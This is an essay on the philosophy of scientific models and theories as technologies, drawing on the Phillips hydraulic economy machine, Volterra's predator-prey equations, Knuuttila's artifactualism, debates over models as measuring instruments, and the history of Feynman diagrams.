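# Scientific models and theories as technologies, and whether models are defined by their use

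## Models, theories and technologies

Scientists often study one thing to learn about another. An engineer drags a small wooden copy of a ship through a tank of water to learn how the ship will behave at sea. An ecologist writes down a pair of equations to understand why the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. The copy and the equations are models, and the parts of the world they are used to study, here the ship and the animals, are called their target systems. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1920s over what models are, how they relate to theories and how anyone learns from them.

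One family of answers compares models with technologies. A technology is a thing or technique that people devise to get something done, such as a pump, a plough or a way of tanning leather. Most technologies are artifacts, meaning things people make for a purpose, and an artifact that someone uses to act on something else is a tool. Some philosophers group models with pumps and ploughs, and a few would include whole theories. The comparison is attractive partly because it is vague. It covers at least three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others. An example helps to separate them, preferably a model that is plainly a machine.

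### The Phillips machine

In 1949 Bill Phillips, a New Zealand engineer who had turned to economics at the London School of Economics (LSE), built a model of a national economy that ran on water. Bissell (2007) describes in *The Moniac* how Phillips's friend Walter Newlyn, a junior economist at Leeds, persuaded his head of department to advance £100, and how Phillips and Newlyn built a prototype over the summer in a garage in Croydon. Newlyn did much of the sanding and gluing. They used air force surplus pumps and the windscreen wipers of a Lancaster bomber, and a friend who owned a factory for dolls' eyes made some of the smaller parts. That November Phillips demonstrated the machine to economists at LSE, who were impressed enough that the School paid for an improved version. About fourteen machines were eventually built, according to the Science Museum Group's *Phillip's Economic Computer*.

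The machine is roughly two metres tall and uses water to represent money. National income enters at the top as a stream. One branch carries off taxes, another carries off savings, and the rest is spending on consumption. Further pipes carry imports and exports. The stream in a pipe shows a flow of money, while the level in a tank shows a stock of it. Floats in the tanks open or close valves elsewhere through pulleys, so a change in one place affects the others. Water leaves a plain hole in a tank faster when the tank is fuller, but doubling the depth does not double the flow. To make the outflow proportional to the depth, Phillips cut tapered slots that narrow upward, with a width inversely proportional to the square root of the height.

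The basic unit is a single tank that stands for a market. The inflow *u* is what producers deliver, the outflow *v* is what consumers take, and the level *w* is the stock of goods in between, so that

*u* − *v* = d*w*/d*t*,

which means only that stocks grow by whatever comes in and does not go out. Phillips then supposed that all three quantities depend on the price *p* in fixed proportion, with everything measured from the point where the market is in balance: *u* = *ap*, *v* = *bp* and *w* = *cp*. Now let consumers suddenly want an extra amount Δ*v*. Substituting gives

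*c* d*p*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*)*p* − Δ*v*,

and the solution is

*p* = [Δ*v*/(*a* − *b*)] × [1 − e^((*a* − *b*)*t*/*c*)].

If producers supply more and consumers buy less when the price is high, and the price is low when stocks are large, then the price rises towards a new level, Δ*v*/(*a* − *b*), quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A student using the machine can see this by changing the setting of a valve and watching the water settle, without solving any equations. The machine can also model relationships that have no simple formula, because anyone who can draw the curve can fit it to the mechanism.

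Pens attached to the machine plotted the results, and an economic cycle of several years took a few minutes. Its claimed accuracy was plus or minus 4 per cent, which made it a mediocre calculator, but it was much better for teaching. Newlyn recommended it for tutorials with one or two students who had met several apparently conflicting ideas and were trying to reconcile them. Students could lower tax rates or increase the money supply and see what followed. Farber (2012), in *Historical Echoes*, notes that a drastic enough change could splash water onto the floor. One machine was a mirror image of the rest, so that two could be connected to represent trading nations. Others went to Harvard, the Ford Motor Company and the central bank of Guatemala. The University of Cambridge has restored one, which is among the few still fully working.

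### Physical, mathematical and computational models

The Phillips machine is a physical model, a material object that stands in for its target. The equations above are a mathematical model of the same imagined market. A program that used those equations to calculate the price in small time steps would be a computational model, a procedure that a computer can carry out.

Many computational models are written as procedures from the start, without an underlying equation. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Frigg discusses in *Models and Theories* (2023), red and blue agents occupy squares on a checkerboard, and an agent moves when too large a share of its neighbours is of the other colour. Even mild preferences for one's own colour can lead to large-scale segregation. Frigg doubts that mathematical and computational models differ deeply, since the same process can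 often be written as a continuous equation or as a step-by-step algorithm, and scientists derive each from the other. That seems right, but the separate term is still useful. A computational model of cognition is one whose target is a mental process such as remembering, learning or choosing. Researchers typically give the program the same task they gave to people and compare its answers with people's.

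All models simplify, and many deliberately distort their targets, a practice called idealization. Physicists, for example, calculate with frictionless planes, and economists with agents who know everything. Even when a model copies its target faithfully in some respect, carrying a result over to the target requires knowing how the two are related. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out, an engineer with a 1:100 model of a ship cannot find the ship's drag by multiplying the model's drag by a hundred, because the two quantities are related in a complicated, nonlinear way that engineers have to study separately. The Phillips machine also needs a conversion rule. In *Implementation-as*, Wiggershaus (2023) gives the example of a litre of water that stands for one million pounds or five million US dollars, depending on whose economy is the target. The users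 have to agree on the rate because nothing in the plumbing fixes it.

### Three accounts of theories

A theory is harder to identify than a model. Newtonian mechanics, evolutionary theory and quantum theory are standard examples, and each covers far more than any one model. Scientists use the two words loosely (the "standard model" of particle physics is a theory), while philosophers have tried to be stricter and have produced three rival accounts of what a theory is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) calls them syntactic, semantic and pragmatic, after the division in linguistics between the form of expressions, their meaning and their use.

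The syntactic account of theories came mainly from the logical empiricists, a movement centred on the Vienna Circle. It treats a theory as a set of sentences in a formal language. Some of the sentences are axioms and laws containing terms such as "mass" or "temperature". Others, called correspondence rules, connect those terms to things people can observe, for instance by equating the *T* in a gas law with the reading of a well-calibrated thermometer. A theory written this way is explicit enough for a logician to check. Critics objected that the account also implies an absurd number of theories. "If *p* then *q*" and "not *p*, or *q*" are logically equivalent but different sentences, so if a theory is nothing more than its sentences, rewording it produces a new theory. Frigg thinks this objection is misdirected and that philosophers abandoned the linguistic approach too readily.

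On the semantic account, a theory is a family of mathematical structures rather than a set of sentences. These structures are models in the logician's sense, meaning that they make the theory's axioms true. Patrick Suppes and his colleagues, for example, described Newtonian particle mechanics using a set of particles, a set of times, and functions that give each particle its mass, its position and the forces on it. Anything of that form that satisfies their seven axioms is a system of particle mechanics, whatever language the axioms are written in. Defenders of the account disagree about how such a structure relates to the world. Some look for isomorphism, an exact one-to-one match between the structure and the phenomena or data, and others accept similarity in chosen respects. The Phillips machine is a model in a different sense from Suppes's, since its purpose is to represent an economy,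 not to make axioms true. Much confusion in this literature comes from mixing up the two senses.

Defenders of the pragmatic view explain theories and models through what scientists do with them. They hold that theories contain analogies, worked examples, standards and skills as well as sentences and structures. Mauricio Suárez and Nancy Cartwright, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that theoretical knowledge resides "in machines, techniques, experiments and applications as well" as in words and formulae. Users and purposes are also part of the definition of a model. In 1965 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote that object A is a model of object B to the extent that an observer can use A to answer questions about B. *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere 2004) gives the formula "S uses X to represent W for purposes P." The pragmatic view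 fits well with calling theories technologies but does not require it. Despite its name, it also does not require accepting the American Pragmatism of Charles Peirce and William James.

### Realism and instrumentalism

Giere illustrates how purposes bear on belief with two models of water. A physicist models water as a collection of molecules to study diffusion, while an engineer models it as a continuous fluid, with no molecules, to study flow through pipes. Both models work, but they cannot both be literally true of the same water.

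Scientific realism is the view that successful science gives us reason to believe its claims about the world, including those about things nobody can observe, such as electrons and gravitational forces. Instrumentalism is the view that a theory or model is an instrument, which scientists can use without believing its claims about unobserved things. An instrumentalist can use both models of water without deciding what water is, but a realist will want to know. Giere thinks the molecular models have the better claim to describe what water is, because a physicist could in principle use them to explain why the continuous models fit so well, whereas nobody could derive Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles suspended in water, from a model of water as a continuous fluid.

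People often take the claim that models are tools as a form of instrumentalism. Suppe (1998), in *Theories, scientific*, observes that a philosopher's analysis of theories tends to influence their position on realism. But the analysis does not logically imply that position. One can regard a model as a tool and still believe its results, as people believe a thermometer's readings.

### Three claims under one slogan

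Someone who says that models are technologies may mean any of the following.

- Models are artifacts. People make them, for a purpose, out of whatever materials suit: perspex, equations, code. The position known as artifactualism grows out of this claim.
- Use settles which model a model is. This is a claim about individuation, that is, about what makes something the particular thing it is. If it is true, two scientists who put the same equations to different uses may be working with two models.
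- A model should be judged by how well it serves a purpose. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of adequacy-for-purpose, a model's ability to achieve a stated purpose for given users, methods and circumstances.

Even if a model is a tool, it does not follow that its purpose is what matters about it. And even if its purpose is what matters, it does not follow that the purpose makes it the model it is or sets the standard it has to meet. These steps are easy to take without noticing, but an ordinary hammer is enough to show that each needs further argument.

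Showing that models are artifacts, and that scientists ought to judge them by how well they do a given job, does not by itself show what makes two models the same or different. An artifact's merit can depend on its use even when its identity does not. A hammer used as a paperweight is still the same hammer, but we judge it by different standards. A good hammer needs a sound handle, a hard face and decent balance, while a good paperweight only needs to be heavy and stay put, so a hammer with a cracked handle can be bad for hammering but perfectly adequate as a paperweight.

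The claims are also independent in other ways. A stone from the beach can be an excellent paperweight although nobody made it, so a thing can be judged by its use without being an artifact. People fault portraits for being poor likenesses, even though a portrait is as much an artifact as a hammer. Someone could also hold that a scientist's use of a model determines what the model is about, and therefore which model it is, but still insist that only accurate models are good.

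Use also seems to settle the identity of some things. When a chess player loses a rook and puts a pebble on its square, the pebble is that rook only because the players treat it as that rook, though the pebble itself hasn't changed. Frigg quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Rom Harré, that "nothing is a model as such", meaning that an object becomes a model when somebody uses it as one. But this is a weaker claim than the one about individuation, because use might make a thing a model and still leave open whether a second use would make it a different model.

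Two of the three points are clear for the Phillips machine. It is an artifact, and its users had good reason to judge it differently for teaching and for calculation. Individuation is harder. Suppose a lecturer uses the machine to model the British economy in the morning, then announces after lunch that each litre now stands for dollars and that the target is the United States. The tanks and pipes have not changed, so it is the same machine, just as the hammer is the same hammer, but it is much less clear whether it is also the same model. Wiggershaus goes further and notes that, on different assumptions, the same device counts as a special-purpose analog computer instead of a scientific model.

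## The case for treating models as tools

The Phillips machine is clearly an artifact. A bolder claim is that being an artifact explains how people learn from a model, even one made of equations or code. Margaret Morrison and Mary Morgan argued for this in a chapter of their 1999 collection *Models as Mediators*. They described models as "technologies for investigation" and wrote that "the power of the model only becomes apparent in the context of its use".

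Morrison and Morgan begin their argument with how scientists build models. Marcel Boumans, who examined economic models for the same book, found that they combined theoretical notions, mathematical techniques, data, policy views and metaphors. A model built this way draws on both theory and the world but follows from neither. If scientists simply deduced it from a theory or read it off the data, it would add little to either. Morrison and Morgan think this partial independence lets scientists use a model as an instrument on both, much as a hammer can fix a nail to a wall partly because it is separate from them. Scientists can use the model to explore what a theory implies, or to design a better experiment.

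This is a good reason to stop thinking of models as by-products of theories. But partial independence can't be the whole explanation of how people learn from models, since a horoscope is also partly independent of astronomy and of the world. Morrison and Morgan also count representing among the things models do. Their view is therefore a form of hybrid artifactualism, which explains modelling through the making and handling of artifacts but still relies on the idea that models represent their targets. Radical artifactualists try to do without representation. In *Representation and Artefactualism*, a reply defending representation, Sartori treats Morrison and Morgan's chapter as the starting point of a broad and diverse artifactualist camp.

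### What a model is made of

The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila thinks Morrison and Morgan didn't sufficiently develop their best idea, that scientists learn by building and manipulating models. In *Models, representation, and mediation* (2005), she proposed treating models as epistemic artifacts, things people make to gain knowledge.

Knuuttila wants a new approach because of a dilemma, which she sets out at length in *Modelling and representing* (2011). If models give knowledge because they represent their targets, we need an account of what representing is. One answer is that a model represents its target by sharing its structure, for instance by being isomorphic to it. But isomorphism runs in both directions, so the British economy would represent the Phillips machine as much as the machine represents the economy. Worse, a model with the wrong structure would fail to represent its target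 at all, rather than represent it badly. The other answer is that a model represents whatever its users use it to represent. This gets the direction right and leaves room for error, but people can use almost anything to represent almost anything, so the fact that a model represents its target no longer explains why anyone learns from it.

Knuuttila's solution is to look at the objects scientists work with. Philosophers often think of a mathematical model as an abstract structure or an imagined system that the written equations merely describe. Knuuttila (2017), in *Imagination extended and embedded*, objects that imagined systems are in people's heads, where colleagues cannot inspect them or check that they are all imagining the same one. Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, adds that some models, such as high-dimensional simulations, cannot be run in anyone's head, which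 is a large part of why scientists need computers. She therefore counts the equations as part of the model, just as the tanks and pipes are part of Phillips's.

She then distinguishes a model's representational mode from its representational medium. The mode is the kind of symbol system the model uses, such as algebra, diagrams or English. The medium is the material that carries the symbols, such as ink, a digital computer or living cells. English is one mode with two media, speech and writing.

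A children's game shows how much the mode of representation can matter. Two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people find this quite hard. But if the numbers are arranged in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, every winning set is a row, column or diagonal. The game is then noughts and crosses, which a seven-year-old can play well. In experiments published in 1997, the cognitive scientist Jiajie Zhang found that people reason differently with different representations of the same abstract structure. The historian Ursula Klein gives a scientific example, the chemical formulas that Jöns Jacob Berzelius introduced in 1813, which she calls "paper tools". Chemists could use them to try out possible compositions by rearranging letters and numbers on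 a page, with hardly any rule except that the quantities had to add up.

The importance of the medium varies much more. Whether a mathematician uses chalk or a marker pen makes no difference, but the medium matters a great deal in the San Francisco Bay model, a water-filled replica covering an acre and a half, which engineers used to show that a plan to dam the bay would be disastrous. It matters most in the repressilator, a loop of three genes, each of which represses the next. Biologists designed it with a mathematical model and then built it inside *E. coli* bacteria, because they could only find out whether living cells can run a type of circuit familiar from engineering by using a model made of living material.

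The claim that the medium shapes what scientists can infer is strong for physical and biological models, but for equations it is mostly a claim about the mode. A defender of abstract structures can reply that the square makes the number game easier to play without changing which moves win. That is true, but scientists have limited memories, and a theory of how they learn from models leaves out much of the answer if it ignores what they find easy or hard. The more serious difficulty is that if the notation is part of the model, rewriting the equations seems to produce a new model. The syntactic account of theories had the same problem with sentences.

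### Models built to answer questions

Knuuttila also calls models "erotetic" devices, from the Greek for asking a question. In her view, scientists build a model around a question and leave out or distort whatever would get in the way of answering it. Her main example is the predator-prey model that the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra published in the 1920s. Many ecologists of the time thought that animal populations rose and fell because of changes in their environment. Volterra asked whether one species eating another could be enough to produce these oscillations.

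Let *N* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. The model is

d*N*/d*t* = *N*(α − β*P*)

d*P*/d*t* = *P*(δ*N* − γ).

Without predators the prey multiply at the rate α, and without prey the predators die off at the rate γ. The constants β and δ measure how much the prey lose and the predators gain when they meet. The two populations are in balance when *N* = γ/δ and *P* = α/β. To see what happens away from the balance, consider the quantity

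*H* = δ*N* − γ ln *N* + β*P* − α ln *P*.

The rate of change of *H* is (δ*N* − γ)(α − β*P*) + (β*P* − α)(δ*N* − γ), which is zero, so *H* stays constant. *H* is lowest at the balance point and rises in every direction from it. Populations that start off balance therefore stay at one value of *H*, like a walker who stays at one height on the side of a bowl. They circle the balance point forever, so the answer to Volterra's question is yes.

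According to Knuuttila and her colleague Andrea Loettgers, Volterra had long wanted to bring the methods of physics into biology and economics, and some odd figures for fish in the Adriatic after the First World War gave him a good opportunity, though people often tell the story as if he had set out to explain the figures. His model reflects the tools he used. It treats population size as a smoothly varying quantity, as differential calculus requires, and it treats all members of a species as identical to keep the equations manageable. Knuuttila sees these simplifications as part of the design because they made the question answerable, whereas a philosopher who thinks a model should be as accurate as possible will see them as defects to be repaired later. Other questions need other tools, such as the simulation of individual animals that Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman built from the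 model. The simulation is harder to analyse but can be used to study encounters between neighbours, which the original equations leave out.

Much of what scientists learn this way concerns possibilities. Knuuttila (2021), in *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling*, argues that artifactualism explains this kind of knowledge better than accounts based on representation do. Schelling's checkerboard model, for example, barely resembles a real neighbourhood. Knuuttila sees it as a demonstration that mild preferences about neighbours can produce segregation. A model can demonstrate this without depicting any actual city.

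Volterra's original model shows that predation alone can produce endless population cycles under its exact assumptions, but this possibility is less informative than it may seem. If the prey crowd one another even slightly, so that their growth slows as their numbers rise, the cycles die away and the populations settle down. Showing that any real animals oscillate because of predation alone takes further work. Knuuttila accepts the general point, and notes that modellers often can't tell which of their assumptions is responsible for a result.

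Knuuttila argues that a model's justification comes partly from the theories, data and mathematical methods that went into it, and partly from comparing its results with those of other models, experiments and observations, which she calls triangulation. The repressilator came out of going back and forth in this way between mathematical models and experiments on cells. This is a convincing description of how scientists work, and more realistic than the idea that they compare a model directly with the world and check for a resemblance. But the theories and data that go into a model can justify it only if they are themselves right about something. Knuuttila does not deny this, or that many models represent their targets well, but she argues that people can learn from a model even if it does not accurately represent any actual target.

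### A parser for English

*A Parser as an Epistemic Artifact* (Knuuttila and Voutilainen 2003) discusses a computer program that Atro Voutilainen, a computational linguist, had helped to build. The program is one of Knuuttila's earliest examples, and an unusual one, because its builders could not easily have said what it was a model of.

A parser works out the grammar of each sentence in ordinary text. This one uses Constraint Grammar, a method Fred Karlsson devised at the University of Helsinki. Between 1989 and 1992, Karlsson, Voutilainen, Arto Anttila and Juha Heikkilä applied it to English as part of a European project on managing and retrieving documents. The program first looks up every word and attaches all the labels the word could have. In "the run was long", for example, "run" could be a noun or a verb. The program then applies a large set of constraints to remove labels that don't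 fit the context. A constraint might remove the verb label from any word directly after "the", which leaves "run" as a noun. Further constraints identify "run" as the subject of the sentence.

Linguists wrote the constraints by hand after studying large collections of text. Some constraints hold without exception, while others record tendencies, which the linguists accepted would sometimes be wrong. A textbook grammar is supposed to separate correct English from incorrect English, but the constraints do not, and the parser labels even a clumsy or ungrammatical sentence as well as it can.

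The parser contains a great deal of hard-won knowledge about English, and its output is roughly what a trained linguist would write in the margin. But it can do its job well even if people don't understand "the run was long" by attaching a verb label to "run" and then deleting it. It therefore looks more like language technology, such as a spellchecker, than a model of how the mind handles language. Linguists still learn from it, because when a constraint misfires, they find out something about English or about a flaw in their system of labels. Even deciding what counts as a correct answer takes research, and in 1999 Voutilainen published an experiment on how far human judges agree when they label the same text.

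Knuuttila and Voutilainen conclude that models are material things that belong to some purposeful activity, and that people can both study them in their own right and use them to study something else. They also think their view covers many things that scientists call models but that the semantic account of theories leaves out.

The parser shows that people can learn from an artifact without first agreeing on its target. It is weaker evidence that there is no target. One could argue that the constraints represent regularities in written English, whatever happens in readers' minds. A stricter philosopher could also deny that the parser is a model, since scientists use the word loosely and nobody has to follow their usage.

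### Models of things that do not exist yet

Engineering presents a different sort of difficult case, since someone who designs a kayak on a computer has a model of the hull before any kayak exists. Currie (2017), in *From Models-as-fictions to Models-as-tools*, asks what such a model is supposed to resemble. He argues mainly against fictionalists, who think scientists engage with models much as readers engage with stories, but the question is awkward for anyone who thinks models work by resembling their targets.

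Currie's second objection concerns content, which is what a model means or is about. Fictionalists often hold that a model must have content and gets it from somebody's interpretation. Currie replies that in some design work, a model only has to produce the required outputs. For example, if a program reliably calculates how thick a hull must be, the hull's designer need not care whether each intermediate step corresponds to anything in water or fibreglass.

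Currie concludes that models are tools, meaning material objects that people put to particular uses in particular contexts. A tool has a vehicle, which is the object itself, and function-relevant properties, which matter for its job. A hammer's function-relevant properties include the hardness of its face but usually not the colour of its handle. Many models also need content to do their jobs, and Currie wants to keep what fictionalists say about those models, but he denies that every model needs content.

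His first objection can be answered by comparing a shopping list with a till receipt. Both may name the same groceries, but if the list doesn't match what's in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake, whereas if the receipt doesn't match, the receipt is wrong. *Models in Science and Engineering*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, similarly distinguishes two directions of fit. A scientist adjusts the model to fit the target, while a designer builds the target to fit the model. A plan can therefore represent a kayak that doesn't exist yet, much as a list can name groceries that nobody has bought.

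The objection about content is harder to answer, but it shows only that the user must interpret the model's final result. The designer can ignore what happens in the middle of the calculation, but has to read the final figure as millimetres of fibreglass and not as knots or dollars. Boon and Knuuttila, in *Models as Epistemic Tools in Engineering Sciences*, treat engineering models as aids to reasoning about how to create or improve a device or a material, and such reasoning is hard to do if the figures have no meaning.

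### Measuring instruments or instruments for thinking

Several philosophers have argued that some models are literally tools because they are measuring instruments, like thermometers. The literal reading needs an argument because a hammer acts on a nail, but it is not obvious what an equation acts on. Florian Boge, in *Models* (2025), reconstructs three arguments that models are measuring instruments and rejects them all, though he considers only mathematical models and computer simulations, not physical models.

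Morrison supplies the first argument. To measure *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, a physicist can time a pendulum and use

*g* = 4π²ℓ/*T*²,

where ℓ is the length of the string and *T* the time of one full swing. A one-metre pendulum takes about 2.006 seconds, which gives 9.81 metres per second squared. But the formula assumes small swings and various other simplifications, and an accurate result needs a detailed model of the apparatus to correct for them. Since physicists can't make the measurement without the model, Morrison argues, the model is functioning as a measuring instrument. Boge replies that measuring consists partly of physical actions and partly of inferences, and that the model belongs with the inferences. Being indispensable isn't enough. If the only technician who can work a detector is useless before her coffee, the coffee maker is indispensable too.

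Wendy Parker describes a thermometer in a very small cup of hot tea. The thermometer changes the temperature of the tea, so its reading needs correcting, and a computer simulation could make the correction and display the result. Parker argues that the simulation's output can then be the outcome of the measurement. Boge holds that the thermometer is a measuring instrument because the tea causes the mercury to move. He imagines a clairvoyant physicist who knows in advance what state a system will be in and keeps adjusting a dial to match. The dial would always be right, but it would measure nothing. Simulations have a similar problem, because an unexpected result comes from the model, the code or the hardware, whereas an unexpected thermometer reading may be due to the tea.

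Parker agrees with Morrison only in the sense that a programmed computer can be part of a measurement process. On that reading, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "instrument".

The last argument comes from particle physics and draws on Boge's own earlier work. Physicists tune the free parameters of their simulations to data, sometimes from the very experiment they are analysing, much as a technician calibrates a gauge where it will be used. Both do this to reduce error. Boge now answers that two things can share a purpose and still do different jobs. Measuring the mass of the top quark, a particle that decays within about 10⁻²⁵ seconds, takes both detectors and simulations, and each adds its own uncertainty. Physicists have to build a detector with smaller cells to reduce the uncertainty from limited resolution, and think of a better model to reduce the uncertainty from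 the simulation.

Boge proposes instead that models are cognitive instruments. They help people understand how observed things are connected, and people can base inferences and actions on that understanding. The understanding need not be entirely true. The model behind the ideal gas law gets the interactions between molecules badly wrong, yet engineers use the law successfully within limits. An astrologer's model may be just as satisfying to the person who holds it, but it is not a useful guide to action.

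Distinguishing the two kinds of instrument also helps us understand scientific change. Physicists once thought certain experiments revealed the properties of tiny lumps of matter, and now think they reveal disturbances in fields. They could repeat the same laboratory procedures but describe what they were measuring quite differently, because their models had changed.

The causal test seems right for equations and simulations, and it rules out the most literal version of the claim that models are tools. Hybrid artifactualists don't need that version, and they can accept that models are cognitive instruments without accepting Boge's view that models may be wrong about everything unobserved and still serve their purpose. A realist might well reply that the best of these instruments work because they are at least partly right about what can't be observed.

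Boge and Knuuttila disagree more about the role of pen and paper. Boge describes revising a model as a process of thought to which writing is incidental. Knuuttila holds that much of the thinking happens in the writing, and the number game is some evidence for her view. A model may be more like a slide rule than a hammer or a thermometer. A slide rule is an instrument in the most ordinary sense, and an engineer can use one to calculate the load on a bridge it never touches, provided they know what the numbers stand for.

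## The case for treating theories as technologies

Theories are harder to see as tools than models are, mainly because people ask whether a theory is true, which nobody asks about a slide rule. According to Newton's theory, for example, any two bodies attract each other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance between them, and that claim is either true or false. Someone who thinks theories are technologies can accept this, since a tide table is also full of claims that are true or false, and sailors carry it as equipment. But showing that theories are useful isn't enough. Proponents have to show that making and handling something is central to what a theory is, as it is with a pump or a way of tanning leather. The best evidence comes from historians who have studied the daily work of theoretical physicists.

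### Learning to work a theory

Andrew Warwick, a historian of physics, uses the phrase "theoretical technology", and his studies of how theorists acquire their skills make its meaning clear. Galison and Warwick (1998), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the cultures of theory, complain that historians had treated experiments as hands-on work tied to a time and place, but theories as ready-made products independent of both. They wanted historians to study theorists' work as closely as laboratory work.

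Warwick's main example is the University of Cambridge. Before the nineteenth century, undergraduates there read books and debated aloud, but did not have to solve hard mathematical problems on paper. As written examinations spread, tutors began teaching small classes of students of similar ability and drilling them on past papers. These students developed far more technical skill than earlier generations. Warwick's *Masters of Theory* extends the argument to Einstein, claiming that Cambridge physicists' responses to his work depended on what they had learned to do as undergraduates. General relativity was awkward for them because the Cambridge course did not include its mathematics, which most theoretical physicists elsewhere didn't know either. Physics Today's review of *Masters of Theory* credits the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington with changing this through a 1918 report and his later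 books and courses.

A Cambridge mathematician in 1917 could have read a summary of general relativity, believed it, and still been unable to use it to calculate the orbit of Mercury. Such a person has the theory in one sense, but doesn't know how to use it. In *The Shaping of Inquiry*, a survey of histories of this kind, Camilleri (2015) connects this point with Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions. Kuhn thought that a physicist's knowledge lies more in being able to solve problems when required than in remembering definitions and rules.

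### What Feynman diagrams compute

David Kaiser has written the most detailed history of a theorist's tool, in his study of Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. He points out in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* that the main task of most theorists since the mid-twentieth century has been to calculate.

Richard Feynman devised his diagrams for quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. According to QED, two electrons repel each other by exchanging virtual photons, which are short-lived particles of light. They can exchange any number of photons, and an exact calculation would have to include every possibility. But each extra photon multiplies a contribution by *e*², where *e* is the electron's charge, and *e*² is about 1/137 in suitable units. An exchange of two photons therefore matters less than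 a hundredth as much as an exchange of one, and an exchange of three less than a ten-thousandth as much. Physicists can get a good approximation by keeping the first few contributions and dropping the rest, which is called a perturbative calculation.

In practice, even the second round of terms was very hard to calculate. One of Werner Heisenberg's students tried in the mid-1930s and ended up with hundreds of terms, some four or five lines long. Many such terms also came out infinite.

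Feynman's method was to draw the possibilities first and do the algebra afterwards. Suppose an electron scatters off an electromagnetic field. The physicist wants its amplitude, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of the event. In Kaiser's simplified notation, each virtual electron travelling from *x* to *y* contributes a factor *B*(*x*,*y*), each virtual photon contributes *C*(*x*,*y*), and each vertex, where a photon line meets an electron line, contributes *eD*. In the simplest diagram the electron meets the field once, so the amplitude is just *eD*. In the next, the electron emits a virtual photon at point 1, meets the field at point 0, and reabsorbs the photon at point 2. That diagram has three vertices, two virtual electron lines and one virtual photon line, which translate into

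*e*³ ∫ *D* *B*(1,0) *D* *B*(0,2) *D* *C*(1,2),

where the integral covers all the places at which these things could happen. At the next level there are seven different diagrams, each with five vertices. The physicist draws them all, turns each into an integral, removes the infinities by a further procedure called renormalization, and adds up the results.

Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used the diagrams in this way to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism. They got 1.001147, in units where the simplest theory gives exactly 1, and the result agreed very well with experiment. Eight years later, other physicists found mistakes in the algebra that affected the fifth decimal place. Tom Kinoshita of Cornell later extended the calculation to 891 diagrams and thirteen decimal places.

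### How the skill spread

Feynman presented his diagrams to 28 theorists in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948, and the talk went badly. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting, and others asked in exasperation what the rules were. Even Hans Bethe, a leading expert on QED who worked with Feynman at Cornell, needed repeated coaching. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers were still writing to one another to find out why each got a different answer to the same calculation.

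The diagrams succeeded mostly because of Freeman Dyson, a younger colleague who had talked at length with both Feynman and Julian Schwinger, the inventor of a rival method without diagrams. Dyson wrote down the rules, derived them from first principles, and proved that Feynman's method was mathematically equivalent to Schwinger's and to that of the Japanese physicist Tomonaga Sin-itiro. He published all this before Feynman's own papers appeared.

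Physicists needed personal teaching as well as printed instructions to learn the diagrams. In the autumn of 1948 Dyson joined eleven other junior theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where they all shared one room because the new offices were unfinished. Dyson taught the others, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Between 1949 and 1954 the Princeton postdocs and the people they trained wrote more than four-fifths of the articles in the *Physical Review* that used the diagrams. One of the postdocs advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change topic or leave graduate school, because nobody in town could teach the method. Soviet physicists, cut off by the Cold War, took up the diagrams at a comparable pace only after they began meeting American colleagues again in the mid-1950s.

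The figures alone can't prove that people needed a teacher, since departments without a Princeton postdoc may also have cared less about the problems the diagrams were useful for. But the Pennsylvania student and the three correspondents with their three answers did care about those problems. Physicists seem to have learned to use the diagrams much as people learn glassblowing, from someone who already knew how.

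### Tools that outlast theories

Fewer than a fifth of those articles used the diagrams for long calculations in QED. More than half were about nuclear particles, to which the original method did not apply. The equivalent of *e*² for nuclear forces, written *g*², seemed to lie between 7 and 57. If *g*² is 10, each further exchange contributes ten times more, rather than 137 times less as in QED, so dropping the later terms makes no sense. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!"

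Physicists kept drawing Feynman diagrams anyway. Some used them to sort the reactions that new accelerators were producing, or to guess which of two effects would be stronger when they could calculate neither. In the early 1960s, Geoffrey Chew and his group at Berkeley tried to build a new theory of nuclear particles on the diagrams and discard the framework from which Dyson had derived them. Physicists had no systematic way to use the diagrams for perturbative calculations of nuclear forces until a 1973 discovery in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force.

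Crease (2019), in *Paper tools*, concludes that theorists' tools, like experimenters' tools, can outlive the theories they were made to serve. Feynman diagrams are an imperfect example. They outlasted several attempts at a theory of nuclear forces and spread to the physics of solids and even gravity, but physicists still use quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory the diagrams were made for. A clearer example is the mathematics of the ether, the invisible substance in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave. Camilleri describes the historian Jed Buchwald's argument that Hendrik Lorentz built his theory of the electron by reworking mathematical tools from that tradition. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept much of the mathematics.

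### Mathematical instruments and cognitive artifacts

Bohr had made a related suggestion long before Feynman's talk. After Heisenberg introduced quantum mechanics in 1925, Bohr wrote that the new theory depended on the "mathematical instruments" of higher algebra. In *What is quantum field theory, technologically, mathematically, and philosophically?*, the philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky takes the expression literally and reads Bohr as treating quantum mechanics as a technology that predicts the probabilities of experimental results but doesn't describe what quantum objects do between measurements. On this reading, theoretical physics connects two technologies, the mathematics and the measuring apparatus, and either could become obsolete.

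This would make a whole theory an instrument, which is a stronger claim than the history of the diagrams suggests. But the phrase itself applies to the algebra, and the rest is Plotnitsky's interpretation. On this view, a prediction that a detector will click half the time is still either right or wrong, but the theory doesn't describe unobserved things. This is a form of instrumentalism, which needs a separate defence.

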